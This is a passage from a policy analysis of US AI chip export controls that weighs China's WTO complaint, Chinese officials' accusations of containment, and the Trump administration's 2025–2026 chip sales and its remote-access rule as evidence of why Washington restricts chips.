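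The control on weights is the feature that most clearly supports the AGI account. Officials were preparing for models more powerful than those in use, and they treated the model itself as something a rival must not get. A defense official who expected such models to help design weapons would have wanted the same protection. The containment account explains the control less well, since Chinese businesses could already use many good open models. The bureaucratic account hardly explains it at all, because BIS was entering a new field rather than repairing an old rule. The exemption for open models weakens the AGI account only if officials expected open models to keep up with the best closed ones. BIS may also have had little choice about the exemption, because American export law leaves published information largely uncontrolled.

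This is better evidence of what officials wanted in January 2025 than of what they wanted in 2022, before ChatGPT spread worry about AGI through the administration. The opposition to the framework also shows that people could support one of its aims and reject another. David Sacks, President Trump's AI advisor, agreed that the government should keep advanced chips from reaching China but objected to limiting legitimate sales to everyone else. When BIS abandoned the framework in May 2025, it kept the restrictions on selling the best chips to China.

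## China's trade complaint and official statements about US motives

On December 12, 2022, about nine weeks after BIS issued the chip rule, China filed a complaint against the United States (case DS615) at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main international trade treaties and settles disputes over them. In the complaint and in many statements since, Chinese officials have argued that Washington uses national security as a pretext for keeping China behind. They had no part in the American deliberations, so their opinion of the motive is weak evidence by itself. But the complaint also quotes American documents, which readers can check to see whether they support it.

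### What China alleged

The full text is in the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), the official Spanish version of the complaint. China argued that export controls should serve international security and respect commitments against the spread of weapons. It accused the United States of using them instead to keep its lead in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. China cited Washington's restrictions on civilian goods and commercial companies as clear proof, and said they were meant to weaken other countries' scientific and technological development.

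Most of the legal claims fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Others concern patents and services.

| Treaty provision | What it requires | What China alleged |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I | Treat exports to all members alike | Washington puts exports to China through stricter licensing |
| GATT Article XI | Do not ban or limit exports, including through licenses | The license rules restrict sales to China |
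| GATT Article X | Publish trade rules promptly and apply them fairly | BIS imposed the new requirement on some companies before publishing it |
| Patent agreement, Article 28 | Let patent owners transfer and license their patents | The controls prevent this |
| Services agreement, Article VI | Regulate services reasonably and impartially | BIS does not administer its limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories in this way |

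None of these claims depends on why the United States adopted the controls. A license rule that treats China worse than other countries could break Article I even if officials approved it purely for security reasons. Motive matters under GATT Article XXI, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It covers three situations: trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a government has to use this exception in good faith and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests.

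China's lawyers therefore had a reason to allege an economic motive whether or not they believed in one, and their wording seems to have changed accordingly. In December 2022 they called the controls disguised trade restrictions with a political motivation and did not mention Article XXI. By September 2023 they alleged "political and economic motivations" and argued that the security exceptions could not justify the controls, according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026). A political motive might still be a security motive, so the earlier wording would have done less to defeat a US defense based on those exceptions.

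### The American documents in the complaint

China's best-known exhibit is Jake Sullivan's speech of September 16, 2022. In its complaint, China quotes Sullivan as saying that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that export controls can be more than a preventive tool. Sullivan said both things, but about different countries. The second remark followed a passage on Russia that China replaced with an ellipsis, so a reader would think Sullivan was describing a plan to damage China.

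The complaint also leaves out Sullivan's statement that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. This is surprising, because the statement is better evidence for the containment account than the remark about Russia.

China's complaint also quotes the passage on American leadership in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and presents this leadership as the improper goal of the whole system. The quotation is accurate, but a footnote in the complaint gives the rest of the passage, in which Congress told officials to keep checking how the controls affect American competitiveness and to avoid harming it. In context, Congress was mainly warning that controls could make American companies lose their lead by cutting them off from customers. The passage gives officials a reason to restrict less, though someone could also use it to justify holding back a competitor.

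China also quotes the October 2022 rule, in which BIS wrote that it meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop AI and supercomputing, and make its own advanced chips. The quotations are accurate, and they show that BIS intended to slow Chinese technology, but they do not show why. China did not quote the military and surveillance reasons that BIS gave in the same rule.

China based its claim about publication on a report that Nvidia filed with American securities regulators. The filing confirms that Nvidia learned of its license requirement six weeks before the rule came out. China is right about the sequence, but the early warning is not evidence of any particular motive, since BIS would have feared stockpiling whatever the controls were for.

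Some of the complaint's figures describe the US export control system as a whole, so they are poor evidence of why BIS added AI chips. China counted about 2,800 items on the main US control list and about 1,800 in the international agreements it recognizes, so Washington controlled roughly 1,000 items on its own initiative. China also said that traders have to work through at least 29 steps to find out what the US regulations require. The list and the steps apply to exports to many countries, and Washington built most of this system long before 2022, for purposes that include crime control and counterterrorism.

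Jaffe reports that China's revised complaint of January 2025 contrasted the American presumption of denial for China with a presumption of approval for some other countries. The complaint also objected that BIS required licenses for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even when the goods were going elsewhere. These facts show that Washington was concerned with Chinese companies themselves, not just with goods entering China. But all three strategic accounts predict this, because a Chinese company could train a powerful model, help the army or strengthen China's economy from a data center in Malaysia.

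The complaint does not mention the products BIS did not restrict, such as older chips and most consumer electronics. Their exclusion from the controls is the strongest evidence against China's theory, so its lawyers had no reason to bring it up.

### The American reply and the state of the case

The United States agreed to hold consultations but denied that the WTO could decide the case. In its January 2023 letter, quoted by Jaffe, it called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" and said it could determine for itself what its security required. Taiwan and Russia both asked to join the talks. The United States refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting that Russia had a substantial trade interest in the case. It accepted Taiwan, whose companies had earned 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador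 to the WTO, repeated in the letter accepting Taiwan's request that the organization could not resolve security issues.

This reply doesn't address motive. Officials would make the same argument whether their purpose was purely military or they wanted to ruin a competitor, because in either case they would prefer not to have foreign judges examine their reasons. The United States had also used the argument to defend President Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminum, which it imposed on allies as well as on China. WTO panels rejected that defense on December 9, 2022, three days before China filed its chip complaint. Washington's refusal to let the WTO judge the chip controls therefore doesn't suggest that it had anything special to hide about them.

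China had objected to the use of the same exception before. *How could China respond to recent US export controls?* (2022), a post on a trade law blog, describes an earlier WTO meeting at which China's delegate said that invoking national security without objective evidence was an abuse. The delegate quoted an American trade agenda that described tariffs as "forms of leverage to persuade other countries to take our concerns seriously". The quotation suited an argument against tariffs, and it shows that Chinese diplomats were already accusing Washington of using security as a pretext in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

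The oldest precedent favors the United States. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that Washington required licenses for exports to some European countries but not others. The other governments declined to examine whether this was discrimination and considered only whether the security exception covered it. The complaint failed by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia in favor. According to Jaffe, governments have avoided the question of discrimination ever since. South Korea raised it against Japan in 2019 but withdrew its case in 2023 before a ruling. The United States, the European Union and Japan made no claim under Article I when they challenged China's limits on rare earth exports.

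Jaffe therefore doubts that China would win on Article I and thinks Article XI, which covers export restrictions, is more promising. He calls the legality of the American controls "a surprisingly close call". Tao Du and Ziwen Ye, writing in a 2023 volume of Chinese views on WTO reform, suggested that export controls might break the treaty, but Jaffe found such earlier analyses brief and short on supporting argument.

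China had revised its complaint three times by January 2025, but it had still not gone before a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026. A complaining country can request a panel after 60 days of unsuccessful consultations. China may have decided that a ruling would achieve little, since the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, when the United States' blocking of new appointments left it without a quorum. It may also have had doubts about the ruling it would get, because a narrow reading of Article XXI could be used against China's own security-based export restrictions, which now cover goods including rare earth magnets.

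No neutral body has examined China's claim about American motives, and none is likely to soon. The WTO complaint gives China an official document to cite. The Commerce Ministry called the filing a necessary way to defend China's "legitimate interests", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

### What Chinese ministries and Xi Jinping have said

China's Foreign Ministry responded on October 8, 2022, the day after the rule came out. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that the United States was abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" because it needed to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony," The Independent reported.

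Two days later the Commerce Ministry issued its own statement, which focused more on the damage. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reports that a ministry official objected to the effect on both Chinese companies and American exporters. The official was answering a question about several American measures, including the addition of 31 Chinese organizations to a list of buyers that BIS had been unable to check.

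Mao broadened the charge on October 11. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 11, 2022* (2022) records her as saying that no country should "abuse their sci-tech advantages to suppress other countries' development". She also said that no restriction could hold back Chinese science and technology. The two statements are compatible, since an attempt at suppression can fail. She used the first to present China as the victim of an injustice and the second to assure Chinese companies and investors that it would do little harm.

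On October 14, 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security and of imposing curbs "for political purposes" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Chinese officials have used the word "overstretching" ever since. It implies that a country may restrict some exports for security reasons, which China could hardly deny while doing so itself, and that Washington has merely gone too far.

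President Xi Jinping used stronger language when he met business representatives in Beijing on March 6, 2023. He said that Western countries led by the United States had carried out all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China, bringing unprecedented challenges to its development, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023). Foreign reporters treated the remark as a direct accusation. McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’*, took Xi to mean that Washington was trying to isolate China and hold back its development.

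Xi did not mention chips, however. He was reviewing the five years since the Communist Party congress of 2017, which included the trade war, the campaign against Huawei and new American military partnerships in Asia. The chip rule came only at the end of that period. He was also speaking to business owners after a year in which China's economy had grown by just 3 percent. In the same passage he blamed the pandemic and domestic economic pressure, but foreign hostility was a convenient explanation for a government that had just abandoned its strict pandemic policy.

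China's state media softened Xi's accusation for foreign readers. A China Daily website published CCTV's Chinese report with an English version that left the accusation out. China Daily's own English article, *Xi reaffirms support for private sector* (Xu, 2023), kept it, writing that Western countries "have tried to contain and suppress China", but did not mention encirclement. The fuller version was meant for a Chinese audience, which makes it less likely that Xi was trying to influence foreign opinion, but he also had domestic reasons to make the accusation.

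The State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, replied that Washington wanted to coexist with China (Rockbridge Report, 2023). Janet Yellen and Sullivan made longer denials the following month. In April 2023, China's representative asked the WTO to review the chip restrictions of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and asked whether the three had made a secret deal (Ip, *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*). The suspicion was well founded, since the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed that January to join the restrictions. But allies would coordinate for almost any purpose, so the agreement does little to show what the US motives were.

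### Two accounts of the 2023 summit

Xi put the accusation to Biden in person near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, four weeks after BIS had tightened the chip thresholds. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and to deprive the Chinese people of their "right to development". He asked the United States to lift its sanctions and not to "scheme to suppress and contain China".

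The right to development comes from a 1986 United Nations declaration that only the United States voted against. By using the phrase, Xi presented the chip controls as the kind of wrong that poorer countries have long complained about. That argument is probably more persuasive in Africa or Southeast Asia than a complaint about processor sales to some of the world's largest technology companies.

According to the Chinese account, Biden replied that the United States was glad to see China prosper and did not seek to "contain or suppress China's development" or to separate the two economies. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains neither this denial nor Xi's complaint. It reports only that Biden promised to keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against US security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".

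The two documents probably differ because they were written for different audiences. The Chinese government could later hold Biden to his reassurance, so it had reason to publish it. The White House had reason to leave it out because an election was a year away and Biden's opponents were likely to call him soft on China. Nothing suggests that either side invented anything, but a reader of only the American account would not know that Biden had denied the containment charge to Xi in person.

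ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* compares the two accounts and concludes that Xi does not accept that the technology restrictions are a security matter for the United States. Biden said they were needed for security and would continue. The two leaders therefore disagreed about the motive, and neither offered the other any evidence.

Xi also moves too quickly from a claim about technology to a claim about the economy. Yellen had already said that any economic harm was a side effect, and Xi's "nothing but" rules out that possibility without arguing against it.

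A year later, at his last meeting with Biden, Xi answered Sullivan's slogan about a small yard and a high fence. He said that "small courtyards with high walls" were not what major powers do, and that decoupling was no solution, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biden Xi Talk Chip Export Controls in Final Meeting* (2024). Xi was criticizing American conduct more than making a claim about American motives, since his objection applied even if the restrictions were as narrow as Washington claimed.

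China's official response to the November 2026 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, was milder still. The Commerce Ministry said the next day that it firmly opposed the rule, complaining that it interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted the global chip industry (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The reported statement describes harmful effects but attributes no motive to Washington. Because the rule was so clearly about AI computing power, the ministry might have been expected to say more about it if it had wanted to accuse the United States of trying to win an AI race.

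### State media and Chinese analysts

Chinese newspapers often go further than the ministries. On October 10, China Daily (2022) cited commentators who saw the rule as part of a "well-calculated and systematic push to contain China's rise in technology", pursued at the expense of American chip companies. The Foreign Ministry had not claimed in its first statement that such a plan existed. The American record shows a small group with a definite purpose working against reluctant departments, which is less systematic than the commentators supposed.

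Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, has come closest to describing the controls as a contest over AI. *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, November 2026) attributes to experts the view that Republicans and Democrats share the goal of keeping American technological superiority and "limiting China's progress in advanced AI". This fits the AGI account better than a general charge of containment does. But advanced AI is not AGI, and the article also describes the controls as part of a wider effort to slow China's technological rise. Its other examples of that effort include an order to remove DeepSeek's products from Department of Homeland Security computers, sanctions over intellectual property, and warnings that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American AI models.

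These measures have little in common apart from their target. Cutting off the best chips might slow Chinese AI a great deal, but removing a Chinese chatbot from government computers would barely affect it. Hu and Liu treat both as evidence of one campaign, which makes their explanation hard to test.

In an interview, He Weiwen, an analyst at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, discussed American politicians' plans to investigate Nvidia's sales to China. He expected them to ask why the White House had allowed the sales and whether officials' personal financial interests had played a part. He thus recognized that a president who approves chip sales and a Congress that objects to them may want different things, which is more realistic than assuming a single American strategy.

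The technology analysts Tao quoted mostly discussed the effects of the restrictions. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications specialist, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are expensive. Others discussed the H200, which Washington had agreed in January 2026 to consider for sale to China. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said the chip's main strength was running trained language models and that Huawei's chips could already do much of that work. Ma Jihua, another industry analyst, said companies that had counted on the H200 would have to change their plans after shipments stopped, and might switch to Chinese chips sooner.

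Xiang's admission deserves some weight because it goes against the official line that no restriction can hold China back. It suggests that the controls affect the training of large models, as their designers intended, but it does not show what the designers hoped to gain from that effect.

All these analysts spoke to a party newspaper, which chooses whom to quote. Chinese specialists have more room in academic writing, though their universities and institutes are mostly state-funded and open disagreement with Xi would be risky. *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究*, an article on the WTO's security exceptions in a Chinese international law journal, recounts how Washington kept tightening its rules after the complaint. It then reports that China considers the controls politically and economically motivated, with American technological leadership as their particular aim. The article attributes this view to the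 Chinese government, as a lawyer normally would when describing one party's case, so it does not independently confirm that the view is correct.

### Why nobody in Beijing mentions AGI

According to China's official account, the United States wants technological dominance in general. The WTO complaint, the Foreign Ministry's statements of October 2022 and Xi's remarks at the 2023 summit do not mention AGI. The complaint mentions artificial intelligence when it quotes BIS on limiting China's AI capability. At the summit, Xi described AI as a subject on which the two countries could cooperate, and he and Biden agreed to hold government talks about it.

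Chinese officials had several reasons not to describe the controls as part of a race to AGI, even if they were convinced that Washington was in one. Although a rival should notice if it is in a race, the lack of that description in their statements is therefore weak evidence against the AGI account.

The Chinese government seems to have thought about AI differently from the Americans who designed the chip ban. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the researcher Kyle Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that its leaders are convinced AI will transform the economy and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but that building a machine equal to people at everything is not their main goal. People who think this way would naturally see a chip ban as an attack on their economy. They might be right about how much the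 ban matters to China but misjudge what it meant to its designers.

The WTO case gave China another reason not to say that Washington was trying to be first to develop an AI powerful enough to overturn the military balance. Saying so would have helped the United States invoke the security exception, so accusing it of economic rivalry was far more useful. The military accusation would also have been awkward in public, because it implies that China might use such an AI against the United States, and Beijing wants other countries to see its technology as peaceful.

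The omission therefore changes the odds very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials had a 10 percent chance of publicly accusing Washington of racing to AGI if it was doing so, and a 5 percent chance if it was not. The chance of no accusation would then be 90 percent if Washington was racing and 95 percent if it was not, so the omission would lower the odds of the AGI account by about 5 percent.

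David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama administration, also doubted that a race with China drove most American decisions. He told the same podcast that talk of a race struck him as an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy", and he thought the idea was more deeply rooted in China. Edelman was speaking in 2026 about AI policy in general, and he had left government years before the chip rule. His remark is a good reason to be wary of politicians who now use the race to argue for power plants and light regulation, but it is weak evidence about Sullivan's staff in 2021.

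### How much the Chinese statements prove

Beijing's use of the word "containment" is very weak evidence of US motives, because Beijing would have used it in almost any case. On October 13, 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" when asked about the new US security strategy, which aimed to keep a competitive edge over China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (2022)). At the 2023 summit, Xi complained about export controls, investment screening and sanctions in a single sentence. If Chinese officials would call the chip controls containment 99 percent of the time when that was the main motive and 95 percent of the time when it was not, their use of the word should raise the probability of the containment explanation from 25 percent to just under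 26 percent.

Repeated Chinese statements about technological hegemony add almost no evidence about US motives, because spokespeople, state newspapers and diplomats follow a common line. The statements are good evidence of how the Chinese government wants the world to see the controls, and probably of how many of its officials see them. Those officials could sincerely suspect that the restrictions follow a plan, having watched Washington restrict Huawei, China's supercomputer centers and then its whole advanced chip industry.

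China's specific claims are more valuable, though some are better supported than others. Chinese officials are right that the US government wants to keep a technological lead, restricts civilian companies, and meant to slow China's progress in AI and advanced chips. American officials said as much in documents that China quotes accurately but selectively. This is evidence against the explanation that BIS cared only about chips going into weapons.

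The charge that national security is a pretext is weaker. It relies on the assumption that a restriction on civilian goods can't have a military purpose, and the United States answers that Chinese civilian companies supply the army. China has not refuted that answer in the complaint or in its leaders' public remarks. It could have tried to show that its AI companies are separate from its armed forces, but its policy of military-civil fusion would have made that difficult.

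The charge that Washington wants to deny the Chinese people their development is the least well supported. China has produced no American document in which an official treats a poorer China as a goal, though its lawyers had strong reason to look for one. This is modest evidence that officials did not express such a goal publicly, and much weaker evidence about what they wrote in secret memos.

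## Selling and restricting chips under Trump, 2025 to 2026

Chinese diplomats had long accused Washington of using export controls for economic gain, and American officials had always denied it. The denial became much harder to believe in 2025, because the Trump administration allowed exports of controlled goods in return for rare earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's sales. In November 2026, the administration issued the strictest chip rule of its term. Any explanation of why the United States restricts these chips has to account for both the deals and the rule.

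### From the H20 ban to the H200 licenses

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had given much the same reason for its first supercomputer listings ten years earlier. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China.

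The H20 was no safer in August than it had been in April. Trump now called it "an old chip" and "obsolete", words that reminded two analysts who spoke to The Wire China of Nvidia's private talking points. But the chip's age would have been just as good a reason not to restrict it in April. An unnamed official replied that Trump had at least imposed controls on a chip that Biden had left free to sell. That is true, though a license requirement restricts very little if the government approves sales for a fee. By the end of August, officials had not put the fee into any regulation, and BIS had approved some licenses under which Nvidia might ship chips without paying it.

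On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a 25 percent share. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and far above the license threshold. In January 2026, BIS set out the conditions under which it would consider such sales case by case.

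| Condition | What the January 2026 rule requires |
|---|---|
| Performance | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Volume | China gets no more than half as much of a given chip as US customers do, and the exporter certifies that US supply is sufficient |
| End users | No military users, and buyers have to screen the people who use the chips, including remotely |
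| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States checks the chips first |

Officials probably chose the chips they were willing to sell and then set the performance limits just above them. AMD's MI325X, for example, scores about 20,900, just under the limit. The testing condition also helped the government raise revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that travel from Taiwan to an American laboratory are imports, on which the government can charge a 25 percent tariff.

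The end-user condition departs furthest from the reasoning behind the 2022 controls. Biden's officials had banned sales to all of China largely because they thought nobody could reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones. In the January rule, BIS again relied on sellers and buyers to make that distinction.

The policy also came to resemble the one that Jake Sullivan had rejected. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Blackwell and then Rubin succeeded. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Rubin systems were reaching American cloud companies by November 2026. By then China could apply to buy chips two generations old, as it could buy chipmaking equipment in the 1990s.

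Few H200s have arrived in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026, that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the latest count, the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report of August 19 carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). xAI's data center in Memphis already held about ten times that many comparable chips in early 2025. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center processors in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

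These small numbers are poor evidence of what Washington wanted, because Beijing was also limiting purchases. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. American officials had therefore approved the sale of perhaps ten times as many chips as the first two buyers received.

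### The bargaining account

According to the bargaining account, the administration treated the controls as something to trade. In one version, Washington restricts goods so that it can release them in return for concessions from Beijing. In the other, it sells American companies permission to export. Controls are most useful for the first purpose when China badly wants the goods, while the second requires only a company willing to pay.

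Chip-design software is the clearest case of the first version. In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, Washington restricted sales of the software. It lifted the restriction in July, once Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales. The danger posed by the software had not changed during that time. The Wire China also reports that officials drafted the control without BIS staff, who would normally have assessed whether it served national security.

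The Trump administration sought something from both Beijing and the chip companies in return for allowing H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that allowing the sales was part of the agreement with China over magnets, so Beijing had in effect given something for them. The companies later agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China.

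The money was too small to be a good reason for the policy. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received would have brought in

20,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $150 million

Sales of a million chips would bring the federal government $7.5 billion, roughly a tenth of a percent of its annual spending. Such a payment can still matter politically, because it lets a president say that the country got something for its chips.

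Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, worried that the trades had weakened the American case for export controls abroad. He told The Wire China that officials had always defended the controls as essential to national security. When other countries, "particularly China", claimed that the controls were economic leverage, the United States had consistently denied it. Axelrod did not say that China had been right, but the software deal made that denial hard for American diplomats to repeat.

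However, the trades support only part of what China alleges. They show that the administration would negotiate over restrictions it had justified by national security, but they count against the larger charge that Washington is determined to hold China back. A government with that aim would not have allowed sales of the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, let alone sales of the H200 for 25 percent.

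In August 2025 Trump said he might approve a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. He never opened Blackwell sales to China, although Nvidia badly wanted them and would presumably have paid for them. White House science advisor Michael Kratsios had said in July that the best chips had to stay out of China but that "we're not necessarily cutting everything off". The administration therefore seems to have been willing to bargain over weaker chips but not over the most powerful ones, and the bargaining account explains only its decisions about the weaker chips.

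### Dean Ball's "nice lie" and the case for dependence

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the administration's July 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that the Chinese military will use AI for whatever it wants whether or not China can buy the H20, and that the controls are therefore really about consumer and business uses of AI.

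Ball is probably right about the H20, since Beijing can give the army priority for chips. The argument is weaker for the controls as a whole, because the army may rely on models that commercial companies train, as Tarun Chhabra argued about the 2022 rule.

Ball's wording also weakens the remark as evidence of a pretext. Officials who told themselves a lie about the military benefits would have believed it, so they would still have acted for military reasons. Ball is also describing what he thinks the controls do, and he did not work in the administration that designed them. His remark is better evidence of how people around Trump saw the policy in 2025, and it suggests that at least one of them thought of it as economic competition.

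The administration's main argument for selling chips was that China should stay dependent on them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology, while keeping its best chips for itself. Programmers who stay with Nvidia's CUDA software are not helping Huawei improve its own. David Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, said Biden's "overzealous regulations" had rested on the assumption that China could not make enough chips to export.

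Treasury officials had made almost the same argument in 2021 and lost to the National Security Council (NSC), which expected Xi Jinping to end China's dependence anyway. The H200 episode supports the NSC's forecast, since the United States offered the chips and Beijing let in only a few. Supporters of sales can answer that the bans since 2022 made Beijing so wary and that it might have kept buying without them, though this can't be tested.

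Officials disagreed about the facts behind the dependence argument. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If he was right, American chips would have relieved a serious shortage. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, thought the H20 deal gave China "a bridge" until it could supply itself.

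### What happened when the specialists left

In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, after a meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. The White House later closed Feith's directorate, where Chhabra and his colleagues had designed the 2022 rule. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. Three people told The Wire China that Kessler had limited access to Lutnick, the cabinet member he worked for.

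The gutting of the agencies was an unplanned test of the bureaucratic account. If agency routines had been driving the controls, the policy should have come to a halt. It did in one respect, as tens of thousands of license applications piled up, keeping chips and tools from Chinese companies even though nobody had decided to withhold them. But the larger decisions moved faster than before, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could now take his case directly to the president. Some officials told The Wire China that the Nvidia deal had less to do with a change of strategy than with having nobody left to devise one.

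The bureaucracy had apparently done more to keep the policy stable than to drive it. When several departments had to clear a rule, as in 2022, a company that wanted to stop it had to persuade all of them, whereas by mid-2025 it only had to persuade the president.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On November 16, 2026, the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy, and the rule took effect three days later. The rule is meant to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using American-based computing power to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It should make it harder for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The document's examples of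 harm include better weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its success in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score as the H100. The limit is a little over a third of that cluster's computing power. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies to separate data centers linked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a large cluster over several buildings. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

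The administration also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States if exporters reported the sales.

The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order had directed agencies to use it as the administration's new name for AI. The term covers ordinary products such as a Chinese shopping assistant, so its use in the rule is not evidence of a race to AGI.

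Chinese companies may still rent as many chips as they like for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that people see online. BIS's stated reason for this exemption was that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption fits a concern about weapons or the most powerful models better than an aim of slowing China's economy, because recommender systems earn enormous sums for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

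Other parts of the rule fit the AGI account less well. The administration formally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, which had been the clearest evidence for that account. It also chose to review license applications for data centers case by case instead of presuming denial. The government can therefore still let Chinese companies rent large clusters, including in exchange for concessions from Beijing.

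### Treasury, the NSC and the timing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. With that statement, BIS seems to have been trying to distance itself from the rule, though the Treasury could also have been claiming credit.

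The Treasury's role is surprising because it had strongly opposed strict controls before the 2022 rule. Graham Allison's model of governmental politics would predict that a department with the same job would take the same position, but the Treasury's leadership had changed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed Commerce for months to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying China with Nvidia chips, and calls the new rule "Bessent's Commerce coup".

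The administration issued the rule days before Trump left for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. That timing fits the bargaining account, which predicts that controls will change in step with summits. But delaying the rule by a week would have been the easiest way to prepare for a friendly summit. If officials meant to trade the rule away, they had not done so by early December, when it was still in force.

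Domestic politics explains the timing better. The Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed broke within a week. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics. Officials had been discussing rented chips since at least 2023, so the scandal can't have given them the idea. Like the Taiwan crisis of 2022, the scandal made it easier to adopt a policy they had already prepared. It may also have made the policy stricter, since Morrison Foerster found that some of its provisions were generally unexpected.

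### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

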